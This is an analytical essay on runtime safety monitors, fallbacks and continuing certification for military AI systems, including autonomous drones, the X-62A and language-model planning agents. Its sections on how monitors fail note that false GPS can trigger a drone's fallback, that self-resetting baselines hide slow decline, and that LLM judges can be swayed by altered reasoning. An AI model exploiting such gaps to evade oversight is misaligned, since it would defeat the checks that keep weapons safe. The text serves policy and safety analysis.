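Take the drone's lower limit of 300 metres, and suppose that it is descending at 100 metres a second. The monitor and control surfaces need half a second to detect the danger and respond, and the drone drops 50 metres in that time. The fallback then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 25 metres per second squared. It takes 100 / 25 = 4 seconds to stop the descent, at an average speed of 50 metres a second, so the drone loses another 200 metres. The switching height is

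floor + speed × delay + speed × recovery time / 2 = 300 + 50 + 200 = 550 metres.

The last term grows with the square of the speed, because a faster drone covers more height each second and also takes longer to stop. At 200 metres a second, the drone descends 100 metres during the delay and 800 during the recovery, so it must switch at 1,200 metres. At 20 metres a second, it can wait until 318 metres.

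The monitor therefore has to check height and speed together. A drone at 350 metres that is descending at 100 metres a second has not yet broken the limit, but no command can stop it from breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the limit now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep obeying it.

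A careful engineer would add margins to the switching height, because the altimeter may read 20 metres too high and the complex controller may push the nose down during the half-second delay. A downward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared would raise the descent speed to 105 metres a second by the end of the delay. The drone would then lose about 51 metres before the pull-up and 221 during it. With the 20 metres for altimeter error, the switching height would be about 592 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate such a margin from the fastest possible change in the system's state and the length of one time step.

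Large margins make the fallback take over when it does not need to. The developers of Auto GCAS asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results they decided that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The extra 42 metres in the drone's margin amount to about 0.4 seconds of descent, well under the 1.5-second limit.

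### The X-62A

The best-known trial of machine learning under such protection used the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to be flown by software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Test Pilot School flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time, an average of more than 4,700 lines per flight. The learned agents later fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it.

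Engineers often made the changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already flying, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of an American engineering institute. They also swapped between agents from three companies and a university laboratory. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the aircraft's safety trip system let the team revise an agent and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness or safety problems. This is strong evidence that testers can try new versions quickly under fixed protection. The count of changed lines does not separate the agents from the software around them, so it does not show how much of the protection stayed the same.

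The X-62A also carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI, though Kohler reported that they never had to do so in the dogfights. Wallin's account is that test pilots switched off the dogfighting AI because of its novel manoeuvres, which is compatible with Kohler's report if they did so on other flights. A trained pilot is a far better fallback than any automatic manoeuvre, but an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard. The trials were also easier than combat in other ways. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A lacks real-world sensors, contested surroundings, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat.

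Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, later tested an automatic safety layer on the same aircraft, over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot supplied the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits. Instead of switching abruptly, the software mixed the pilot's command with that of a fallback, which was a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

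Here h is the remaining safety margin, and the constant β sets how early the software steps in. With a large margin, λ is close to 0 and the pilot is in control. When the margin reaches 0, λ is 1 and the fallback is in control.

The software passed all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed above a floor of 18,700 feet and out of closed airspace, even when the pilot rolled towards it. But it exceeded a 4g limit by fractions of a g, because the real control surfaces responded in more complicated ways than the simplified model assumed. The software also took over earlier than necessary near the floor, where the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed against it.

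Treated as independent trials, 14 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 19%. The case for the software therefore rests mainly on the mathematical proof, which depends on the model of the aircraft. The flights helped show where that model was wrong. Trials with a neural network at the controls are less advanced. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related monitor supervised a network trained by trial and error, but only in a simulation of the X-62A built from flight data.

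### Keeping flight software apart from mission software

The US Air Force plans to buy more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly alongside piloted fighters, and it cannot put a safety pilot in each one. For autonomous systems in general, the Department of Defense recommends code isolation, in which developers use separate platforms for critical software, such as flight control, and for the rest. Testers then examine changes to the critical software thoroughly and test other changes more lightly. The department expects most changes to need only the lighter testing, but isolation takes time and money to set up and works fully only if the system has an open, modular design.

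On an uncrewed jet, the mission software might only be able to request a heading, speed and height, and the flight software could refuse a request that would overstress the wings. A supplier could then replace the tactics software without having to show again that the jet flies safely. But target recognition is also part of the mission software, and a jet that flies safely can still attack the wrong vehicle. The department's advice covers this case by including mission-critical code among the parts to protect. A programme that treated only flight control as critical would apply its lightest tests to target recognition, where errors are most likely to kill the wrong people.

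### Narrower claims about agents

A plan for moving supplies has no altitude or airspeed, so these monitors do not carry over directly to language-model agents. Richard and colleagues think testers could still support four kinds of claim about agents if the methods for testing them mature. For the agent that plans a brigade's resupply, the claims might be:

- Bounded mission envelope: testers trust the agent for one role in a stated setting, such as proposing fuel deliveries behind the front.
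- Trajectory-grounded correctness: testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps that led to it, even if the final answer looks acceptable. For example, the agent may have produced a plausible schedule from an old road map.
- Executable constraints: a program checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they take effect. It could block any order that diverts more than 10,000 litres of fuel without an officer's approval.
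- Characterised run-to-run variance: testers know how much the agent's plans vary when they repeat a problem with the same model, tools and starting memory.

Executable constraints are the closest to runtime assurance, and probably the most useful. The checker acts when the model's text is turned into an action, so it works the same way whichever model produced the text. It can enforce a limit on litres but not an instruction such as "support the main attack", which nobody can write as a precise rule. Some researchers propose a looser version, in which the agent obeys a rule with at least a stated probability. An agent that obeyed 99.9% of the time and sent 200 orders a day would break the rule about once every five days.

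Judging the agent's steps is much harder. People cannot read thousands of them, so researchers have tried language models as judges. Richard and colleagues report that a judge's verdict can change when testers reword the instructions without changing their meaning. In one study, the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90% when researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions. The paper recommends using such judges to explore and sort results, not for certification.

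Repeated runs are easier to arrange, but an average success rate can hide a serious fault. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs may fail every time on one kind of delivery.

The condition that methods mature is substantial, because many of the proposed methods exist only as preprints and nobody has validated them in command and control. The paper also leaves out claims about human supervision, which would need trials with operators. The drone's third claim, about operator approval, depends on such trials.

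### What a monitor cannot measure

A monitor needs a measurable quantity, such as height, position, speed or acceleration, and a limit to compare it with. Even for these quantities, the Department of Defense describes working out the boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time as a significant challenge. Combatant status is not a quantity of this kind, because it depends on what the person is doing and on the law, and a soldier who has just surrendered may look much the same as one who has not.

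The drone can monitor proxies for an unlawful attack. It could hold fire within 500 metres of a listed hospital, or when its camera detects more than a few people near the target. These rules would prevent some unlawful attacks, but the hospital list could omit a clinic that opened last week. Engineers could use a second neural network to check the first, but they would have to test it in the same way, and the two might share weaknesses.

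Monitors can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and cross a closed boundary at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, and so might cross the boundary to avoid the ground. This would be a minor breach on a test range but could be an international incident at a national border. Engineers can instead build one monitor that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both limits, but this greatly increases cost and development time.

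An enemy can also exploit the fallback. False GPS signals may not crash the drone, but they could make it calculate a position outside its area, and it would then hold fire and fly home.

In combat there may be no safe fallback. Flying straight home at a steady height is sensible on a range, but it makes the drone an easy target near an air-defence battery. A jammer that shuts down for safety exposes the aircraft it was protecting. Auto GCAS already has gaps, since it does not act during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is too slow. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller margins for low flying, which gives less protection.

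Nagarajan and colleagues explain how the ASTM standard deals with such gaps. Wherever the complex function operates, the designer must provide a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe, or else rule out operation there. Applied strictly, this rule would keep the drone away from many of the places where an army most needs it. A commander could still send it there, but the approval would not cover the flight.

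## Renewing an approval after fielding

A commander who sends a drone outside its operating envelope knows that the approval does not cover the flight. An approval can also lose its basis when the enemy, the terrain or the software changes after testing, and this is harder to notice. Richard and colleagues describe the decision to field an agent as "a continuing act", a description that applies to any system whose maker keeps retraining it.

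Open-ended certification makes renewal routine. The unit monitors the system in service. When a reading or a report crosses a limit the programme set beforehand, testers decide how much to retest, and an official then renews, restricts or withdraws the approval.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose in April the army approved version 1 of the tank-hunting drone's recogniser for daylight use over one desert region, with an operator approving each target. In June enemy crews start welding sheet-metal roofs over their turrets as protection against drones. Operators watching the video report that the drone is passing over tanks they can recognise themselves. The programme had set a limit of ten such reports a week, and one week the unit sends 14.

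The maker collects 5,000 images of roofed tanks, retrains the recogniser and delivers version 2, which finds nearly all of them. But a lorry carrying sheet metal looks more like a roofed tank than an ordinary tank. Version 2 may therefore be more dangerous, because it could mislabel lorries that version 1 did not flag. Testers have to repeat the trial on 299 civilian vehicles with new images, and should add a separate set of lorries carrying sheet metal. The proof about the release area still holds. Testers should also repeat the trials with operators, who caught nine in ten of version 1's mistakes but may catch far fewer of version 2's, since a lorry under sheet metal can fool a person too.

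While the tests run, the official can approve limited use. The army could let version 2 report tanks but not attack them, and keep version 1 for attacks. Version 1 misses roofed tanks, which makes it less useful but no more dangerous to civilians than it was in April. If the reports had been of the drone mistaking lorries for tanks, the official would have had good reason to ground it that day.

How much to retest depends on which earlier results the change undermines. For this drone the answers might be:

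| Change | Earlier results that still hold | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the recogniser on roofed tanks | Release area, behaviour when a link fails | Old images, new civilian vehicles, trials with operators |
| The maker compresses the same model to fit a cheaper chip | The same, and probably most recognition results | Both versions on the same images, with a check of every label that changed |
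| The unit moves from desert to forest | Release area, behaviour when a link fails | All recognition tests, on images from the forest |
| The army fits a thermal camera | Release area | All recognition tests, and flights in which the new camera fails |
| A commander wants attacks without approval of each target | Release area, recognition in the approved region | The whole system without an operator, and a senior review |
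| Nobody has changed anything, but missed tanks increase | Unknown | A search for the cause, before any retest |

### What the American rules require

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, comes closest to requiring this loop. Since December 2024 a programme's test strategy has had to include a plan for monitoring the system to spot changes in the design or environment that call for more testing. The programme manager must write the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. Testers must support automatic alerts or ways to disengage the system, a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode, and "timely detection of data drift".

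The department also wants test plans to state when, how and how often developers train each model, including any training during a test, and to track versions of both the model and the data. This is useful because, according to the manual, two training runs on the same images can produce different models. Testers therefore cannot approve a training procedure and assume that the resulting models will behave alike. They have to test the model file that the unit will load onto the drone.

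The manual contains no numbers for any of this. One programme manager could set the trigger at ten missed tanks a week and another at fifty, and both would comply. That is defensible for a manual that covers everything from paperwork to missiles, but it means the strictness of the loop depends on a document the programme itself writes. The independent test office reviews the test strategies of programmes on its oversight list, so outside testers have a say in those cases.

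The manual's scope is a bigger problem. It covers supervised learning, the training of models on labelled examples, and the department has excluded reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the tank recogniser but not the jammer that learns by trial and error or the language-model agent that plans a brigade's resupply. Those two need renewal most, because they can change without a new release. There is no public sign that the department had revised the manual by early December 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, still lists the manual's parent instruction with its original date of December 2024.

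The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets a further rule for weapons. The directive sets out the senior review of autonomous weapons, but its testing section also applies to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. After initial operational testing, the service must verify and test any further change to show that "critical safety features have not been degraded", using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The independent test office can order additional tests for each new or revised operating state, and possibly a new operational test of the whole system if the "state transition matrix" changes.

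An operating state is a mode, such as searching, tracking, waiting for approval, releasing a weapon or flying home. The matrix lists which mode can follow which. This suits ordinary control software, where a new feature usually adds a mode. Retraining adds none, so version 2 of the recogniser has the same five modes and permitted moves as version 1, even if it now switches from searching to tracking whenever it sees a lorry full of sheet metal. The phrase "any further changes" covers version 2, but the required check concerns safety features, so somebody has to judge whether a target recogniser is one.

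The directive is also unclear about when the duty to retest begins for middle-tier programmes. The duty begins after initial operational testing, but these programmes hold an operational demonstration instead. Since the directive plainly covers weapons that they field, the duty presumably starts at the demonstration.

A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval, so that they fall outside its scope. Retraining on roofed tanks involves two of these, the algorithm and the countermeasures, but deciding whether the difference is substantial again requires judgement. This drone does not need the review while an operator approves each target, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases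 of urgent military need, but that waiver does not cover the testing section.

A drone can lose its exemption as a semi-autonomous weapon without any change in its software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but whose operators make the final decision to attack. If a commander removes that step, the drone moves into a different legal category. Commanders may not do this without specific approval. Before fielding, reviewers must also verify that somebody is monitoring changes in the weapon's "use", data inputs and operational environment. A plan that monitors only the software would miss a commander's decision to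 let the drone attack by itself.

### Whether the rules changed in 2026

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days to issue it and required yearly reviews after that because AI changes so fast. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text still appears to apply.

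The same memorandum requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. If contracts include this requirement, suppliers will have to declare when they replace a model, and testers can respond with a retest. Suppliers and agencies could still disagree about which changes are material, for example when a security fix slightly alters a model's answers. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI in national security, including methods for sustaining a system after fielding.

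Congress may go further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would write the senior review into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and the department to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Programmes could then learn that another unit's drone had already made the same mistake, which they now have no way to do.

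Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover AI across the ministry, from offices to weapons, and expect teams to assure a system throughout its life instead of once at acceptance. Uses with greater ethical risk need approval at a higher level. The publication sets duties for teams but, like the American guidance, no common threshold at which a retrained model needs new tests. The main difference is that the United States has an independent test office with powers from Congress, while the British publication works through the ministry's own chain of responsibility. Unlike the American guidance, the main British document does not leave out generative AI until methods mature.

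### Old tests and plans approved in advance

None of these rules specifies which changes are small enough for a programme to ignore. Engineers and regulators have several ways of deciding this, and version 2 of the recogniser would fare differently under each.

The most familiar is a regression suite, which for a recogniser is a fixed set of labelled images that testers can run again in minutes after every change. Suppose version 1 labels 1,960 of 2,000 images correctly and version 2 labels 1,970. Version 2 may have corrected 30 of the old errors and made 20 new ones, and if most of the new errors are mislabelled ambulances, nobody should release it. Testers therefore have to compare the two versions image by image, and the number of newly broken cases is usually more informative than the change in accuracy.

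A regression suite can show only that old abilities have survived. The April suite contains no roofed tanks and no lorries with sheet metal, so version 2 could pass it perfectly and still be dangerous in June. The Department of Defense asks for an independent test set that grows over time, includes examples unlike the training data and stays hidden from the developers. The set is hard to keep hidden because if testers show the maker the 20 broken images for repair, those images become training material and the testers need 20 new ones.

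Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. A recogniser that mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. If the maker submits 20 such versions in a year, and testers use new vehicles each time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A version that errs only once in a thousand trials still fails the test about a quarter of the time, so testers would wrongly reject about five of 20 such updates. A programme that renews often needs either bigger tests or some credit for earlier results, and deciding how much credit to give takes judgement.

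The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can decide in advance which changes to a device will need a new application. In December 2022 Congress gave it the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on risk. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without a new application, but changes outside the plan go back to the agency.

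A plan for the tank recogniser might allow the maker to add training images of the three listed tank types, taken by the approved camera in the approved region. Each new version would have to pass a test on 299 new civilian vehicles and still classify every ambulance and bus in the regression suite correctly. It would then fly on four drones for a week before the rest received it. The plan would cover version 2, but not a version that recognised a fourth type of tank.

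The army would gain a line that everyone had agreed on in advance. Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a weapon's safety review if its set-up and purpose are the same, unless a significant change has introduced a new danger, according to the department's own statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This rule is reasonable for a radar that one service has already checked and another wants to borrow, but it is nearly circular for a retrained recogniser, because finding out whether retraining has created a new risk requires testing. A plan avoids this by requiring the tests for every version and reserving the full review for changes in kind.

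The medical model is weaker in war for two reasons. First, a hospital can often confirm a diagnosis later, with a biopsy for example, so the maker learns how the updated device performs. Such confirmation is harder to get in war. Second, an enemy can change its appearance to defeat a recogniser, which a tumour does not do. The recogniser's maker cannot list countermeasures that the enemy has not yet invented. It can only write a plan broad enough to cover them, and a broad plan gives the official who signs it less assurance.

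### Approving the way the software is built

Another option is to approve the organisation that makes the software rather than each release. The Pentagon does this in cybersecurity. An ordinary authority to operate lasts for a fixed period, often three years, and must then be renewed. In February 2022 the department's chief information officer issued a memo setting out a continuous authority to operate, which a team keeps for as long as it meets standards for constant monitoring, active defence against attacks and a secure process for building software. The team can then release new versions without seeking approval for each one.

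Under this model, version 2 would reach the drones quickly. The maker's automated pipeline would scan the new file, confirm that it came from the approved build system and send it out, perhaps on the same day. The authority concerns the risk to the network, so a recogniser could pass all these checks and still mistake lorries for tanks.

The idea could transfer if the pipeline also ran recognition tests and blocked any version that failed. Its weak point is that people must find and label new images, which is slow and can't be automated away. Record-keeping is improving. Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has required software teams that use AI to write or test code to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved as part of the software's supporting evidence, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers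 programmers' tools, not the recogniser's own training. With a similar record for fielded models, testers would know exactly what had changed between versions 1 and 2.

Hegseth's memo takes the same approach to counter-drone equipment. It called for a single department-wide process within 30 days that would cut the time to authorise tested systems from months to days or weeks. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had issued a corrected version of the memo, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

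### Frozen copies and expiry dates

Neither a pre-approved plan nor a trusted pipeline guards well against slow decline. Suppose each new version is allowed to be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, because testers cannot reliably detect a smaller difference. After 20 versions, the recogniser could be ten points less accurate than the one the official approved, even though every version passed. Drug regulators worry about a similar effect when each new medicine only has to be nearly as good as the last.

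Engineers can prevent it by keeping a frozen reference copy. The army stores version 1 exactly as tested and runs it on the same images as the version in service. A computer at the base can do this after each flight by replaying the recordings. Banks do something similar when they run a new credit model alongside the established one.

Comparing the two versions saves a great deal of labelling, because any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If they see 10,000 vehicles and disagree about 200, the labellers need to check only those 200, or 2% of the images. If version 2 is right about 150 of them and version 1 about 50, version 2 is better by 100 vehicles in 10,000, or one percentage point. However, the comparison does not show how accurate either version is on the other 9,800 vehicles, where the two may make the same mistakes because they share most of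 their training data.

A frozen copy also helps find the cause of a problem. If the system starts missing more tanks and version 1 misses them too, the images have changed, and going back to version 1 will not help. If version 1 still finds the tanks that version 2 misses, the update is at fault and the unit should go back to version 1. The manual requires programmes to be able to revert to prior versions, which works well after a bad update but poorly against a new enemy countermeasure. In the worst case, the older version does even worse against the countermeasure, and the unit has no good version.

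The reference copy becomes less useful over time. By September, most of the disagreements might involve roofed tanks that version 1 could never detect, and any new version would easily do better in the comparison. If the army then makes version 2 the reference, it should keep version 1's results on the original images, or the slow decline can start again. For a language-model agent, the equivalent would be a copy with the approved tools and notes. It would lose its usefulness faster, since an agent with three months of deliveries in its memory ought to differ from one without them.

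Fixed expiry dates need no comparison, because the approval lapses after a set time unless somebody renews it. Richard and colleagues propose that where testers cannot produce evidence about an agent, officials should govern the remaining uncertainty with defined expiry conditions and a named owner. Some of this is already policy for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, so that units can use the equipment while the longer paperwork continues. These approvals are meant to speed up fielding, but any time limit on them also works as an expiry date.

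The difficulty is choosing the date. Suppose the enemy makes an important change at random moments, once every three months on average, which is slower than some of the cycles that observers have described in Ukraine. The chance that an approval lasting t months goes stale before it runs out is

1 − e^(−t/3).

This is 28% for one month and 63% for three months. To keep it below 10%, the approval would have to expire after about nine days, and the testers could hardly keep up. Expiry dates are therefore a poor substitute for triggers that respond to events, but they have the strong advantage of protecting against neglect. If nobody acts, an approval with an expiry date ends, whereas one that relies on triggers continues, whether no alarm went off or people missed it. Because the date is there to guard against neglect, the approval can last fairly long, perhaps six months for the recogniser,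 while the triggers respond to changes by the enemy.

An expiry date can also ground a useful weapon in the middle of a battle because the renewal paperwork is late. The memo tells approvers to treat delay as an operational risk because it can cause this kind of harm. For the drone, it would be better if an expired approval still allowed it to report tanks but not to attack them.

Most programmes would do best to combine several methods. Every programme should include a regression suite, because it takes so few resources. A plan approved in advance suits routine, expected retraining, with each retrained model compared against the frozen copy. An expiry date on the approval provides a backstop for both.

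### What monitoring can and cannot see

All of this assumes that somebody would notice a problem. The drone can record every image, every label and the recogniser's confidence in each, as well as where it flew and how often operators rejected its suggestions. But it usually can't record whether a vehicle labelled as a tank really was one.

Suppose the drones carry out 300 strikes in a month. Later footage or ground troops identify the target in 60 cases, and three of the 60 were not tanks, an error rate of 5%. The unit knows nothing about the other 240, so between three and 243 of the 300 strikes hit something else, or 1% to 81%. The true figure is presumably nearer 5%, but only if the confirmed strikes resemble the others, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Troops confirm targets where they hold the ground. A burnt-out lorry can be hard to tell from a burnt-out armoured carrier,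 and a decoy that explodes looks like a success. Tanks that the drones flew past without noticing do not appear in the strike record.

Confidence scores are available instantly for every vehicle, and a fall in their average is a useful warning that the images have changed. But a steady average proves little, since a network can be confidently wrong. Version 1 may classify a tank under a sheet-metal roof as "not a vehicle" with 99% confidence because it resembles a shed, and the average will go up. The rate at which operators reject the recogniser's results has a similar weakness, because it stays flat whether the recogniser is doing well or the operators are tired and approve everything.

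Monitors can also raise too many alarms. Suppose the software checks 20 quantities a day on each drone, such as brightness, contrast and the share of vehicles labelled as tanks, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the quantities vary independently, a drone will raise at least one false alarm on about 18% of days. In a unit with 30 drones, five or six will do so on an average day. People soon stop reading alarms like that, so programmes have to set wider limits, and the monitor then takes longer to detect a real change.

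The best check is to have people label a random sample of images afterwards. If labellers check 100 vehicles a week and the unit raises an alarm at five or more errors, a true error rate of 1% will cause a false alarm about once in five and a half years. If the rate triples to 3%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is 18%, so the unit will take about five and a half weeks on average to notice. In Ukraine, a countermeasure can appear and disappear in that time. Checking 500 vehicles a week would shorten the wait considerably, but it would require five times as many labelled images from people who have other work. The labellers also see only what the camera recorded, so if sheet metal on a lorry fools them as well as the system, the check will miss the error.

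A monitor can also miss a slow decline if its baseline updates itself. Many monitors compare today's figures with a recent average, because a fixed baseline sets off the alarm whenever the season changes. Suppose the recogniser's accuracy on labelled images falls by half a point a month, and the alarm is set to sound at three points below the average of the previous three months. The latest month will always be just one point below that average, so the alarm never sounds, even though the recogniser has lost 12 points after two years. A monitor that compared each month with the figure from April would have sounded in the sixth month.

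People have to decide when to move the baseline, and they should record why. Richard and colleagues list re-baselining among the work that moves from the test range into service, along with monitoring behaviour, detecting shifting goals and fielding in stages. They divide keeping an agent's evidence current into discrimination, diagnosis and correction. For the recogniser, that would mean telling a real decline from ordinary variation, finding out whether the enemy or the update caused it, and retraining the model, reverting the update or restricting the system's use. A monitor that resets its own baseline fails at discrimination, and the later steps cannot make up for that failure.

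### What programmes do now

The little evidence on actual practice suggests that the loop of monitoring and renewed approval exists mainly in policy documents. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a review that surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which automatically identify targets. Three of the ten said they "don't know" whether their projects will have continuous monitoring after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by National Public Radio. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring.

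Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their officials might reasonably not have known yet. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which the review's director, Alissa Czyz, said is not a department instruction. Still, the manual requires the monitoring plan in the test strategy, before testing begins, so an official on a project that will need a plan should be able to say whether one exists.

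The department authorised ten posts in 2023 for the office that teaches programmes about these principles, and had filled three of them by February 2026. GAO recommended that the department address the shortage and define the responsibilities of the body overseeing AI more clearly. The department agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies to propose an evaluation "harness", a standard test rig that the government could use with any supplier's AI. It wanted the rig to assess new models continuously, as suppliers release them, against benchmarks for particular missions. The journalist Michael Peck reported that the unit also wanted automated attacks on the models, simulations of failing networks, and comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The comparison with people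 alone is the most valuable of these, because an AI's error rate is hard to interpret until officials know how often people make the same errors.

A harness like this would suit the supplier who replaces a language model every few months. The office could use it as a large regression suite, running the new model through the same missions as the old one before any staff officer used it. It would help less with the tank recogniser in June, because somebody would still have to photograph the roofed tanks. The request was also only for a tool, so people would still have to decide what score should end an approval.

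Field trials in 2025 produced failures that were obvious without a test harness. In August, Reuters reported that one uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had run into it and over its deck. In an earlier incident, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed both software failures and human error. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software had stopped responding to commands in a separate Navy exercise in May. It also reported that a test of the company's Anvil counter-drone interceptor had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that failing in tests is part of how it develops weapons.

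The company has a point, because trials exist to find faults. These trials also show which faults are easy to find. Nobody needs labelled data to notice a boat that stops dead or a burning field, and the programme can trigger a retest the same afternoon. A recogniser that has begun to mistake one lorry in thirty for a tank gives no such visible sign. The boats' reported behaviour also raises a question about fallbacks, because idling is a safe default for a single boat on an empty range but a hazard in a crowded formation. Changing that default after the exercise would alter what the boats do in an emergency, so under the directive's testing section an armed version would need new tests of its safety features before it went back to sea.

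## What continuing certification costs and who pays

A system whose approval needs renewing has test costs in every year of its service. New safety tests for an armed boat cost money, and so will the tests after its next software change. By contrast, the Navy paid nearly all the test costs for the anti-ship missile before full-rate production, including the test missiles, the range and the analysts.

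Nobody appears to have published what an American programme spends on renewing the evidence for a fielded AI-enabled weapon. The nearest public source is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), which reviews 13 purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements and asked officials about testing, prices and data rights. It did not choose the 13 purchases to represent federal AI as a whole, and the review gives a price for licences but none for testing.

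### A worked bill for one recogniser

A simple formula shows where the money goes:

lifetime test cost = initial campaign + years in service × (fixed yearly cost + releases per year × cost per retest)

Take the recogniser in the tank-hunting drone, with numbers invented for illustration. The initial campaign costs $20 million and the drone serves for 15 years. The army spends $2 million a year on people who watch the monitors, label samples and look after the simulator, whether or not the software changes. The maker releases four new versions a year, and each retest costs $0.5 million. The total is

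20 + 15 × (2 + 4 × 0.5) = $80 million,

and $60 million of it comes after fielding.

Under the older practice of occasional block upgrades, the army might update the drone in years 3, 6, 9 and 12, spend $5 million on testing each time and do no monitoring in between, for a total cost of $40 million. Renewal costs twice as much, but the army gets 60 releases for $60 million instead of four for $20 million. Whether the extra releases are worth the money depends mostly on how fast the enemy adapts.

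Automation lowers only part of the cost per retest. Suppose each retest spends $0.2 million on running the system on the old images, comparing versions and writing up the results, and $0.3 million on new labelled images, range time and flights with operators. A good automated pipeline might cut the first part to $0.02 million. It would do little to reduce the second, because testers still have to find and photograph 299 new civilian vehicles. The pipeline also needs engineers, who add perhaps $0.3 million to the fixed yearly cost.

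| Illustrative case | Releases per year | Fixed yearly cost ($m) | Average cost per retest ($m) | 15-year total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 80 |
| Frozen model, still monitored | 0 | 2.0 | none | 50 |
| Automated analysis | 4 | 2.3 | 0.32 | 74 |
| Automated analysis, faster releases | 12 | 2.3 | 0.32 | 112 |
| The same, with live trials for one release in four | 12 | 2.3 | 0.095 | 72 |

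Automation saves $6 million if the maker keeps to four releases a year. At six releases the army pays more than it did without automation, and faster releases are usually the reason for building a pipeline. The large saving in the last row comes from skipping live trials for three releases out of four. The army could defend skipping them for a compressed copy of the same model, but not easily for a model retrained on a new kind of target.

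Freezing the model saves only part of the yearly cost, because the army still has to pay for monitoring. The yearly cost hardly depends on the number of drones, so the cost per drone is highest in small fleets. At $4 million a year, it is $4,000 per drone in a fleet of 1,000 and $80,000 per drone in a fleet of 50.

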